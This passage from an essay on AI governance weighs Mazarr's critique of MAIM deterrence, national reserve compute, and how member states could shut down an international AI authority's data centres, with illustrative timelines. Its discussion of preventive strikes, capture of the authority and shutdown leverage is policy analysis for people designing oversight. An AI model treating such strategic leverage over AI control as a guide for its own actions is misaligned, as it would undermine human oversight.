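Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, he writes, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could always strike back. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, and a side that reached superintelligence before it was hit could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other nervously and be tempted to strike on a rumour.

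Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that American data centres be hidden, dispersed and defended. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to leave their own AI projects open to attack. Between two countries with similar AI, Mazarr's arrangement seems less tense, because neither has much to fear from a rival slightly ahead, and he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many small steps.

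His advice would suit the authority's members better than the authority itself. Members with well-protected reserves would have less reason to panic, but if the authority's own sites were equally well protected, members could not stop it. The founders would need an unequal rule that let members shelter their data centres but kept the authority's within reach of its hosts. The authority could reasonably object that this would expose it to extortion and let a single reckless government interrupt services for the whole world.

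### Using both hedges together

Retained capacity and mutual vulnerability are more useful together. Older models would help a country survive after the authority cut it off, which would make its threat to switch off a data centre more credible. A shutdown would in turn give national programmes time to restart while the authority was not advancing.

Suppose again that the authority doubles its computing power every six months. If the eight smaller founders shut down their half of the data centres, they gain six months. That is enough for members whose own chips are already running, who need about four months. Members that need 18 months to rebuild would have to shut down seven-eighths of the authority's computing power, which they could not do without the United States. The Americans would probably help against rogue directors. But the combination works against an authority that the United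 States had captured only if the others have kept working data centres of their own.

A member that could switch off the authority and restart its own programme would also frighten its neighbours, who would have to consider that it might be planning to take the authority's place, even if its government denied it. Because of the same commitment problem that lies behind preventive war, the authority would have a strong reason to act before such a member was ready, although the member may only have wanted insurance.

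Schelling thinks that if a nuclear abolition treaty broke down, the parties might just possibly agree to rearm together, each up to a small deterrent, under the inspectors already in place. A similar provision in the AI treaty might help. If an agreed number of founders shut the authority down, they would restart their reserves as a joint project, with inspectors from every member present and nobody allowed to train alone. The founders would have to settle this when they wrote the treaty, because a six-month delay and a four-month training run would leave them about two months to negotiate.
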